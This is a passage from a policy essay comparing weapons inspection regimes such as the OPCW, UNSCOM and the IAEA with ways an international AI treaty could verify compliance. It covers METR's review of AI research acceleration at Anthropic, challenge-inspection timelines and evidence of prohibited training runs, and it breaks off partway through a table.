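A second dissenter, known only as Alex, appeared in October 2019. According to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019), sympathisers quoted him as saying that most of the Douma team thought the OPCW's two reports "scientifically impoverished, procedurally irregular and possibly fraudulent". The Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers, convened a panel that reviewed his evidence. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, sat on the panel and called the signs of irregular behaviour "convincing" in the foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019).

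WikiLeaks then published an email in which Alex complained that a report "misrepresents the facts", according to Dawn's *Chemical warfare watchdog hits back at Syria report doubters*. He was writing in June 2018 about a draft of the interim report, more than eight months before the final report came out. According to leaked minutes from the same month, which were more awkward for the OPCW, toxicologists had told its staff that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine. In the final report, the mission said of the symptoms only that it could not link them to a specific chemical.

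Fernando Arias, the Director-General, answered that people in any thorough inquiry express "subjective views" and that he stood by the conclusion. The OPCW had already opened an inquiry into the leak of Henderson's assessment. The OPCW (2020) reported "sufficient indication" that two former officials, whom it called Inspectors A and B, had failed to protect confidential information. Arias added that Henderson had never belonged to the mission and that the other former official had left before most of the analysis. Henderson told a meeting of Security Council members in January 2020 that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings" about whether a chemical attack had occurred. He asked for science and engineering to settle the matter, according to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2020).

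The leak inquiry examined who had broken confidentiality and did not test the engineering. The attribution team did test it, using new expert modelling, and considered whether someone had staged the scene. In January 2023 it reported reasonable grounds, its usual standard of proof, to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. This account is much better supported than the staging theory, which requires somebody to have arranged dozens of bodies in an apartment block and carried heavy cylinders upstairs during a bombardment. But the confirmation came from another team in the same organisation, so it was unlikely to satisfy people who thought the organisation corrupt.

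*How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*, a paper by academics who doubted the official account, called for a panel independent of the OPCW to repeat the engineering study. It pointed out that this was feasible because the Syrian government still had the cylinders, with the inspectors' tags and seals on them. Nobody repeated the study, and the main physical evidence stayed with the accused government. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an air attack had destroyed both cylinders at a site about 60 kilometres from where inspectors had last seen them.

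The OPCW had reasons for keeping its internal arguments private. Staff speak more freely in confidence, and in April 2018 Dutch officers caught Russian agents trying to hack into the OPCW's wireless network. But privacy also meant that outsiders could not tell how the OPCW had reconciled its staff's differing views, as Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* points out, and this invited speculation. The critics' *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* went further and argued that secrecy agreements should not bind staff who believe they have seen a crime covered up.

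The OPCW could have published Henderson's assessment in an annex in March 2019, next to the outside engineers' reasons for disagreeing. Russia would still have used it, but the public would have seen his view together with the reply instead of through a leak. A treaty on AI could require inspectors to publish any serious technical dissent in this way, with names removed.

### When the inspectors really were helping spies

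Russia had little evidence for its claim that the OPCW served Western governments. Iraq made a similar claim about UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and it turned out to be partly true.

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began inspecting Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes in 1991, after the Gulf War. Governments lent the commission most of its experts and kept paying their salaries. American, British and Israeli intelligence helped it find what Iraq was hiding, and from the mid-1990s its teams carried radio equipment to listen in on the Iraqi units that moved evidence ahead of inspections. Eavesdropping to detect concealment was arguably part of the inspectors' job.

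In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American technicians working on UNSCOM's remote cameras had hidden equipment in the system to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling the commission's leaders. Three months earlier the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days, after UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The targets included Saddam Hussein's security organisations, and such intercepts would have provided information about them. Iraq never let the commission back in after the bombing.

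Iraq had also lied to the inspectors for years. The espionage did not make their findings about Iraq's weapons false, but it gave Iraq a respectable reason to refuse the inspectors.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Hans Blix, the former IAEA chief who ran it, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but gave them nothing in return. His inspectors went into Iraq in November 2002 and had found no active weapons programme by March 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded. The commission's independence made its findings more reliable, but did not oblige governments to wait for them before acting.

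Blix's rule would be hard to apply under the MIRI draft, which sends everything its technical staff collect to both Washington and Beijing. Each government would openly receive the kind of information the Americans obtained secretly in Iraq. This is more honest, but a host would still have to assume that a rival's intelligence service will learn whatever an inspector sees.

### Protecting a sample, and the people who test it

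The OPCW's strongest safeguards concern physical samples. Inspectors photograph each one where they find it, seal it in a numbered container and sign for it at every handover. This record is called the chain of custody. At the OPCW's own laboratory, staff divide the sample and add decoys, some clean and others containing a known chemical. They send the set to at least two approved laboratories without saying which samples are real. If a laboratory reports nerve agent in a clean sample, the OPCW knows not to trust its other results. The inspected state can keep a duplicate and test it.

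UNSCOM's experience shows the value of giving laboratories the same material. In 1998 an American army laboratory reported breakdown products of the nerve agent VX on fragments of Iraqi warheads. Iraq denied ever putting VX in a weapon. Laboratories in France and Switzerland then tested other fragments and did not confirm VX. Because the laboratories had tested different fragments, their results did not strictly contradict one another, and each side could cite the laboratory it preferred.

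Chain of custody begins only when an inspector takes charge of the sample. It could not cover the days before the OPCW received the material from Khan Shaykhun, and it would not show whether a data centre's operator had altered a log before handing it over.

Other rules protect the staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids them to take instructions from any government. Member states fund the organisation on a fixed scale, so no government pays an inspector directly. A state can reject a proposed inspector, but not after it has received notice of an inspection.

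These rules do not stop large contributors from using their influence. In April 2002 the United States, which supplied more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, led a vote to dismiss Bustani a year into his second term. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Bustani therefore had both personal reasons to distrust the organisation and direct experience of political pressure on it when he joined the Douma panel.

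The remaining safeguard is to publish the reasons for a finding so that critics can challenge them. The Douma report explained its methods in enough detail for critics to attack particular calculations, and the attribution team could then answer them point by point.

### Anthropic's redactions

The closest thing so far to an inspection of AI development took place at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when the company gave access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed staff and studied internal data on test scores, headcount and the computing used for training. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, a question that matters for any proposal to pace AI development.

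Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or three times as fast. They also reported that the team was not unanimous. The Fact-Finding Mission's reports on Douma gave no sign of disagreement.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Brinsa (2026) observed in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR controlled its methods and conclusions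 while Anthropic controlled the evidence.

Outsiders can check only part of the case. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores, and on it Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable assumptions about the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could not rule out that the speed-up was modest. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make publicly. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He is probably right, but outsiders have to trust METR to accept this.

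One reason to trust METR is that it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Another is that it has contradicted Anthropic. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

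This is a weaker test of independence than it looks. A finding of rapid acceleration embarrassed Anthropic over its August report, but it also supported the public call for a slowdown that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been making since September.

Other facts about the review are less reassuring. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. An agreement limiting the pace of AI development might well require that check. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions, and treaty inspectors should not have to worry about that.

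Before the assessment had finished, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and share a research centre with some of them, and wrote that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but this rule does not cover friendships. The complaint about authority is more serious, because a better conflict-of-interest policy could deal with friendships, while only a law or a treaty could stop a company from cancelling a check.

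A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Byrne argued that a reason for not publishing something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it secret. Anthropic can reasonably worry about leaks, but a treaty's governing council could not work if it were refused evidence in this way, because its members would be voting on a verdict without having seen the evidence for it.

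The problem is harder between rival states, because the council would include the competitor. A laboratory report on sarin does not help its readers make sarin, but data on why one company's research has accelerated might help another catch up. Similar fears have stopped inspections before. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information.

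METR has already tried a partial remedy. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in March, METR (2026) judged whether the company had labelled each of five redactions correctly and whether each one affected any of METR's disagreements. An AI treaty could give that task to a small panel drawn from both sides and from neutral countries. The panel would read everything and tell the council which redactions mattered. It would also be an obvious target for spies. In 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account for public AI models and later probed its systems for internal data, although METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive.

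### Who would take the job?

An AI inspectorate needs people who can read a training log and notice what is missing, and most of them can earn far more in industry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers on the most advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million. Few private companies compete to hire chemical weapons inspectors, but an AI inspector's most likely next employer is a company the inspectorate inspects. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, which spreads posts among member states but means it already loses experienced people.

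A conflict of interest came up at METR when a member of its Anthropic team discussed a role with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A treaty could ban inspectors from working for inspected companies for a year or two after they leave, but the ban would make inspectors even harder to recruit.

Governments or companies could lend engineers and keep paying them. That would close the pay gap, but UNSCOM staffed itself this way, and an engineer on loan from a company would have good reason to think about going back. Paying market rates is probably the better choice. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about as much as the OPCW's whole budget but little compared with the cost of a large AI data centre. Member governments might object to paying inspectors several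 times what their own ministers earn.

### Evidence that both sides can recompute

METR worked almost entirely from Anthropic's records and employees, and it neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. The IAEA avoids relying so heavily on the inspected party. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares a state's reports with what its own inspectors collect and with information from elsewhere, such as open sources and other governments. Krawec thinks AI companies could report more voluntarily in the near term, but voluntary reports are of little use against a party that intends to cheat.

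For some questions, AI evidence could be better than chemical evidence. Inspectors can make as many exact copies of a digital file as they like, while a soil sample runs out. Suppose Southland had to log how hard every chip in its data centre was working and send the secretariat a digital fingerprint of the log each day. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file. It reveals nothing about the contents, but any change to the file gives a different code. In a dispute, Southland would have to produce logs that match the fingerprints, and each government could then add up the same numbers itself.

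Fingerprints prove that nobody has changed a log since it was recorded, but the log could have been false from the start. Meter readings that the secretariat collects itself would expose a crude lie. A more thorough check would be to repeat random pieces of the declared training run and compare the results. If Southland had falsified 1 per cent of the pieces, repeating 300 of them would give about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false piece. The chips would need to give closely matching results each time, and the checkers would need the model's weights and training data. Southland would therefore insist that the checks take place in a sealed facility that both sides trusted and that released only whether the pieces matched. The method would not detect a run that Southland had never declared.

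Recomputation works for countable things like FLOP, but the limits that companies and officials discussed in 2026 often concern risk or the pace of research, which are harder to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Two honest chemists with the same sample should agree on whether it contains sarin, but two honest evaluators with all of Anthropic's data might still disagree about whether its research had sped up by 1.3 times or three times. If one evaluator were American and the other Chinese, each government would suspect the other's evaluator of bias.

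## When can inspectors go to a suspected site on demand?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can have international inspectors sent to almost any place in another member's territory within days, and the accused country has no right to refuse. No member appears to have used this power since the Convention took effect in 1997. The IAEA, by contrast, regularly makes on-demand visits, because its own staff can ask for entry at 24 hours' notice without any government making an accusation. An AI agreement could copy either arrangement, but its inspectors would have less time, since an operator can erase a data centre's records in minutes.

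### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The rules are in *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention and, in more detail, in *Part X* of its Verification Annex. Suppose Northland suspects Southland of making nerve agent at a plant it never declared. Northland would normally start with a clarification request. If Northland sends the request through the Executive Council, the Council passes it on within 24 hours, and Southland has the usual ten days to answer. If the answer is poor, Northland can ask again, and the Council can have experts from the technical secretariat study the available information. After 60 days without a resolution, Northland can call for a special session of all the members.

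The Convention encourages governments to try this first but does not require it, so Northland can demand a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, on the first day. Its request must state the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the provisions it thinks Southland has broken and the information behind the suspicion. Northland can hold back the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel, so Southland has less time to learn of it through a leak.

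The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41. If both countries sit on the Council and have to stand aside, the inspection goes ahead if any nine of the others decline to vote against it. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, contrasts this with the Council's ordinary two-thirds rule, under which Northland would need 28 supporters.

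The Director-General must notify Southland at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. If they land exactly 12 hours later, these are the latest times the rules allow at an undeclared site:

| Hours after notice | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | The inspectors arrive at the point of entry |
| 24 | Southland starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and watch the exits themselves |
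| 120 | Southland lets them inside |

Most of the delay comes from arguments over the perimeter. Southland can reject the perimeter Northland has drawn and propose a wider one, and they can then negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours. If they don't agree, Southland's perimeter is used. At a declared chemical plant, inspectors can be inside about 39 hours after notice.

While they wait, the inspectors can photograph the exits, test the air and soil outside the fence, and search departing vehicles. They cannot search people or the staff's private cars. This exemption is sensible when the evidence is too large to take out that way, such as a tank of nerve agent.

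Inside, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. Under *managed access* rules, Southland may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or have inspectors pick a sample of buildings instead of visiting all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it can lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

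The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless Southland agrees to more. The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its office and shows Southland a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. The final report covers the facts and how well Southland cooperated. When the Council reviews the report, it also considers whether Northland abused its right to request an inspection.

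### Why nobody has asked for one

In OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the Director-General reported that members had never requested a challenge inspection or the Convention's other emergency procedure, an investigation of alleged use. They had instead asked for ad hoc missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Britain and Ukraine. Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the OPCW when it set up its Syrian teams, acknowledges in the foreword to Trapp and Tang (2021), *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, that the Convention did not specifically foresee those teams.

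Ad hoc missions are easier to arrange because the host country consents. Outside Syria, the host was usually the country where someone had used the chemical, as when Britain wanted inspectors in Salisbury after the 2018 nerve agent attack. But such a mission cannot search a suspected country's plant without its consent, which is what the drafters designed the challenge inspection to do.

By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser had requested an inspection. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, attributed this reluctance to political calculation, the need to protect intelligence sources and fear of a retaliatory request. All three follow from the design of the procedure, because the accuser has to explain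 its suspicion to the secretariat and the Council, and the accused can demand an inspection of one of the accuser's military bases a week later. Tucker also thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" and more likely to find a pattern of anomalies. An accuser therefore risks helping a guilty government claim that inspectors have cleared it.

Syria shows how much the Convention's deadlines could matter. After the Douma attack, American, British and French air strikes hit three sites, including the Barzah research centre near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017, under a special Council decision, and had seen nothing inconsistent with the Convention. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the three governments should have demanded a challenge inspection. He adds that the clean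 result at Barzah proves little, because Syria postponed the first visit on security grounds, so the inspectors arrived 38 days after notice, and they did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have limited the delay to five days, though it is doubtful that Syria, at war and backed by Russia, would have respected that limit.

The current case is Sudan, whose army is accused of dropping chlorine bombs during the civil war that began in 2023. In April 2025 the United States determined, under a 1991 American law, that Sudan had used chemical weapons the year before, and imposed sanctions. Sudan denied it and complained that Washington had not raised the matter through the OPCW, according to Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. Chad, Benin and Mauritania did use the OPCW that year to seek clarification, as allAfrica's *African Human Rights Commission Urges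 Further Probe Into 'Chemical Weapons Use'* notes.

Sudan appointed its own committee, which told the OPCW in July 2026 that it had found no evidence. The American ambassador, Nicole Shampaine, answered that "domestic bureaucratic mechanisms are not a substitute for treaty compliance" and called on Sudan to admit the secretariat (Flatoff 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). But the United States could have demanded an inspection itself.

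In The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026), former OPCW officials said that leaked videos and photographs looked like evidence of a chemical weapons programme. One of them, Gareth Williams, pointed out that only member states can give the secretariat the mandate it needs. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported that in November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, was still offering Sudan technical help and asking members to share what they knew. Sudan sits on the Council that is examining the allegations and will keep its seat until May 2027, when the members elected in its place take over, as Matiashe (2026) reports in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*.

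Governments do use the clarification procedure, but it guarantees only a reply. On 5 March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain questioned Russia through the Council about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Britain raised the poisoning in the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Russia answered the questions in eight days, within the deadline. In May France wrote to the Council about the matter again (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). The European Union (2026) complained that it had still received no "plausible explanation" on a separate charge, that Russia uses riot control agents against Ukrainian troops.

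The OPCW might also be unprepared for a request. By May 2025, 51 of its 193 members had not named an entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not provided radio frequencies for them. The secretariat has no aircraft of its own and has asked governments to promise transport. In November 2026, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mostly because the United States had not paid, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

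### Other ways to get inspectors to a site

Other systems differ mainly in who can start an inspection and who has to agree to it.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Whose agreement it needs | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Any member | Nobody's, but 31 of 41 Council members can stop it | None |
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA | The host's, though the Board can order it to comply | Romania in 1992; North Korea refused in 1993 |
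| IAEA Additional Protocol access | The IAEA | Nobody's, once the protocol is in force | Regular |
| Nuclear test ban, on-site inspection | Any member | 30 of 51 Council members | None, as the treaty is not in force |
| UN Secretary-General's investigation | Any UN member | The Secretary-General's and, in practice, the host's | Several, most recently Syria in 2013 |

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement allows a *special inspection* when the agency considers a state's information and explanations inadequate. The agency can request one without an accuser or a Board vote, but it has to arrange access with the state. If the state refuses, the Board can declare that access is essential and urgent. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992, after its communist government fell. North Korea refused one the next year, which led to the first crisis over its weapons programme. That crisis probably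 made later Directors General wary of special inspections. The agency did not request one in Syria, even after Syria stopped inspectors from returning to the bombed site at Dair Alzour.

The IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, and about 140 states have brought it into force. It lets inspectors go, with 24 hours' notice, to any part of a nuclear site and to other places where they need to resolve an inconsistency. At a site they are already inspecting, two hours' notice can be enough. The agency normally asks the state to explain the inconsistency first. Because these visits also take place in countries nobody suspects, a request for one does not amount to an accusation.

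The right still depends on the state's cooperation. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit Varamin and one other place in Iran, which was applying the protocol voluntarily. Iran did not let inspectors in until that August and September, but their samples still showed particles of processed uranium. The 2015 nuclear deal had tried to limit such delays. If Iran resisted a request, an eight-member commission could decide the matter by five votes, and the whole process was to take no more than 24 days. That delay was tolerable only because uranium particles are very hard to clean up.

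The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of sensors that can detect an underground explosion, but an inspection requires a request from a member and the votes of at least 30 of the 51 Executive Council members within four days of that request. The team should arrive within six days of the request and may search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, which can be extended to 130. No inspection can take place yet, because the treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China.

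### The Secretary-General's team in Syria

The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons when any UN member reports it. This authority comes from resolutions passed by the General Assembly in 1987 and the Security Council in 1988, and it covers countries that have not joined the relevant treaty. It matters most for biological weapons, because the treaty banning them has no inspectors.

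In March 2013 sarin probably killed twenty people west of Aleppo. Several governments, including Syria's, asked for an investigation. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, appointed a Swedish scientist, Åke Sellström, to lead a team with experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization. According to Sellström's account in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, he was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who.

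The team took five months to get into the country. Syria wanted it to visit only the place in its own complaint, while Britain and France wanted it to look at other alleged attacks as well. The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin hit the suburbs, a short drive from their hotel. Syria agreed to let them visit, and they reached the first site on 26 August, after a sniper had fired on their convoy. They reported on 16 September that they had found "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets had delivered sarin.

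The five-day delay did little harm to that finding, because sarin leaves breakdown products in soil and in survivors' blood. The team's success also owed much to luck, since it was already in the city when the attack happened. If Syria had refused consent, the Secretary-General could not have forced it to admit the team. The procedure therefore needs no vote, but it does need the host's consent. Under a challenge inspection, the host must admit inspectors once another country has accused it.

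### The MIRI draft's terms

The AI treaty that MIRI's researchers published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is stricter on timing than any of these except the Additional Protocol. Under its *Article X*, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the call for an inspection. A country may face at most 20 such inspections a year, a limit the Council can change by majority vote. Both the inspected country and the country that asked for the inspection must approve the team.

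The Council can act on analysis by the treaty's own staff, so no government needs to come forward as the accuser. But every inspection needs the Council's approval, and the draft sets no deadline for that decision. Members also have to know which site is under suspicion to weigh the evidence, so if Southland or an ally sits on the Council, the site's operators could start cleaning up before the 24 hours begin. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, preparations start at once and the location can stay secret until the last 12 hours.

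Letting both sides approve the inspection team should make its report harder to dismiss, but a country could also stall by withholding approval. The draft asks the treaty's agency to keep lists of approved inspectors, which helps only if Southland has approved people who understand AI hardware. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this delay by requiring countries to object to inspectors before notice of an inspection. It also bars nationals of the requesting and inspected countries from the team.

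The limit of 20 resembles the INF Treaty's initial quota of 20 short-notice inspections a year. INF inspectors mostly checked places that the two sides had listed, while the MIRI inspections are for undeclared places. If Southland had one secret site among 200 plausible buildings, inspectors who visited 20 of them at random would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it that year. The quota is therefore large enough to follow up good leads, but far too small to search a country without them.

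### What would be left in the data centre?

During the 24 hours, the MIRI draft allows officials to watch the site and search any people or vehicles that leave. Searching people goes further than the chemical rules, but it is necessary for AI because a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A data connection of 100 gigabits per second could also copy the model to another city in under three minutes, and *Article X* has no rule about network traffic.

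Southland could erase evidence just as quickly. Data centres commonly encrypt their storage, and deleting the key makes everything on a drive unreadable at once. Data in the chips' working memory disappears when the chips lose power. Inspectors would arrive too late to prevent this, even under the fastest inspection procedure in any of these treaties.

Hardware is much harder to hide. Chips like the H200 usually come in servers of eight that weigh more than 100 kilograms each, so a site with 50,000 chips has 6,250 servers that together weigh over 600 tonnes. No operator could remove them in a day without satellites detecting it. The transformers and cooling equipment would remain for months.

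A small site with a thousand of these chips would have 125 servers, which would fit into one or two lorries. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, the chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the November 2025 MIRI draft, in about 29 days. An agreement with a limit this low therefore needs inspectors to arrive within hours. One that only covered runs of 10²⁶ FLOP could use the Chemical Weapons Convention's five-day timeline.

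How much a delay matters also depends on what the inspectors are trying to establish. If Southland has promised to declare every large data centre, an undeclared building full of chips is itself the breach, and the inspectors only have to see it. If the site is declared and the question is what its chips did last month, the proof would be in records that Southland has had time to delete. For declared sites, records the operator had to deposit in advance, such as the daily fingerprints of chip logs, would be more useful than a right of sudden entry.

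An AI treaty could narrow the gap by requiring the operator to preserve evidence. Once notice arrived, it would have to stop deleting anything and log all traffic on the site's outside connections, as a chemical plant's owner has to log departing lorries. Wiping drives would then be a breach in itself, as deleting chip logs would be under a rule to keep them. A stricter rule would halt all work until the inspectors finished. If an hour on one chip were worth $2, stopping 50,000 chips for 84 hours would cost $8.4 million, which a government could afford but would resent losing over a mistaken tip.

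### Protecting weights and code

The Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access measures, such as covering equipment and logging off computers, suit a factory, where the computers are incidental. In a data centre, the same measures would prevent inspectors from seeing what the machines were used for. Model weights and code are also more exposed than a chemical process, because anyone who copies the weights has the finished product.

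Inspectors can learn a good deal without reading either. They can count servers, check chips' serial numbers against a register, see how the machines are connected and read the power meters. If Southland treats the network layout as a secret too, it could cover the cables and let inspectors sample a few. Random sampling works well for detecting a large run. If a secret run had used half the halls at a site, five halls picked at random would include at least one that was used about 97 times in 100, though this would help only if that hall still held some trace of the run.

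Records of past work are more sensitive. Southland could hand over a list of jobs with start times, durations and chip numbers, and black out the names and code. The inspectors would compare the list with electricity data that Southland does not control. If the two disagreed, the Convention's principle would apply, and Southland would have to offer some other proof. The best proof would probably be to repeat parts of the declared training run in a sealed facility.

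Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a similar device for nuclear inspections. It would measure a warhead component behind an *information barrier* and show only a green or red light. They built prototypes but never put them into use. The equipment was hard to trust, because the host fears a hidden transmitter and the inspectors fear a light that always turns green. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose which to use and which to take apart afterwards. A device for AI would itself be a computer with thousands of components, so the inspectors would learn less by taking one apart.

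Britain tested managed access at its own secret sites around 1990 and later. A British official, John Walker, told Tucker's workshop that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided", as long as the host prepares carefully. He also reported that inspectors grew suspicious when hosts were too helpful, and he advised inspectors to follow audit trails. These lessons should carry over to buildings that house AI clusters. They are less reassuring about letting inspectors see code, because an expert who reads a page of training code can remember a useful idea and take it to a competitor. The Convention allows a host, in exceptional cases, to admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area, and an AI treaty might make that the normal rule for code.

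### Could the computers call the inspectors?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose inspections that no government has to request. A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that companies volunteered. Certain anomalies in computing would automatically trigger an inspection. They argue that governments do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator, so verification cannot depend on a government being willing to accuse another.

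Patronage only partly explains why nobody has requested a challenge inspection. It fits Syria, which had Russia's protection, but nobody has requested one against a country without a patron either. Fear of exposing sources and of retaliation would deter an accuser even if the accused had no allies. An automatic trigger would help with both, because the evidence would come from a shared network and there would be no accuser to retaliate against. The case for an automatic trigger is therefore stronger than the patronage argument alone. The Additional Protocol supports it too, since inspectors visit regularly under it without any government having to make an accusation.

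The test ban treaty, the closest technical model, is less encouraging. It has such a network of sensors, but its drafters still required a member's request and 30 votes before anyone could enter a country. Underground explosions are also much easier to tell from ordinary activity than forbidden computing is. Suppose the network checked 500 data centres in Southland every week and raised a false alarm in one check out of a thousand. It would produce 26 false alarms a year, more than the 20 inspections the MIRI draft allows. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce that number but miss more real violations.

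The network would also collect the least data where it is most needed. Companies that volunteer readings are not the most likely to cheat, and a hidden site with its own generators would not show up in grid data. Once Southland knew the thresholds, it could keep a secret run just below them. Someone would also have to set the thresholds and revise them as chips improved. The argument among governments would shift to the thresholds, but at least it would take place before anyone was under suspicion.

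An automatic trigger would be safer if an anomaly at a declared site first led to a clarification request, with a deadline of a day or two and a duty to preserve records. If the operator failed to explain the anomaly, an inspection would follow unless three-quarters of the council voted to stop it. A customer's invoice or a maintenance log would resolve most false alarms without an inspection, and no government would have to make an accusation. Leads about undeclared sites would still have to come from satellites, informants or spies, so the agreement would also need to let governments request inspections.

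## What evidence would show a prohibited AI training run?

To show that a prohibited training run took place, inspectors would have to establish that the chips existed, that they did enough computing to exceed the limit, and that the computing was training. No single measurement covers all three. In experiments published in 2026, researchers identified undisguised training more than 95 per cent of the time from electricity use or from the chips' own readings. But they used at most eight chips, or simulated data, and their methods cannot determine which model the chips trained or how large the run was.

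### Six layers of checking

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) group the possible checks into six layers. They argue that each layer, if fully built, could establish compliance by itself, so if one failed, another would cover for it.

| Layer | What inspectors could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code, data and models each chip ran | Attackers have often broken such features |
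| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The best taps need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, together with re-running declared work | Whether declared work explains all the computing | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | What staff know about a run, its purpose and its location | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
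| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Staff can lie |
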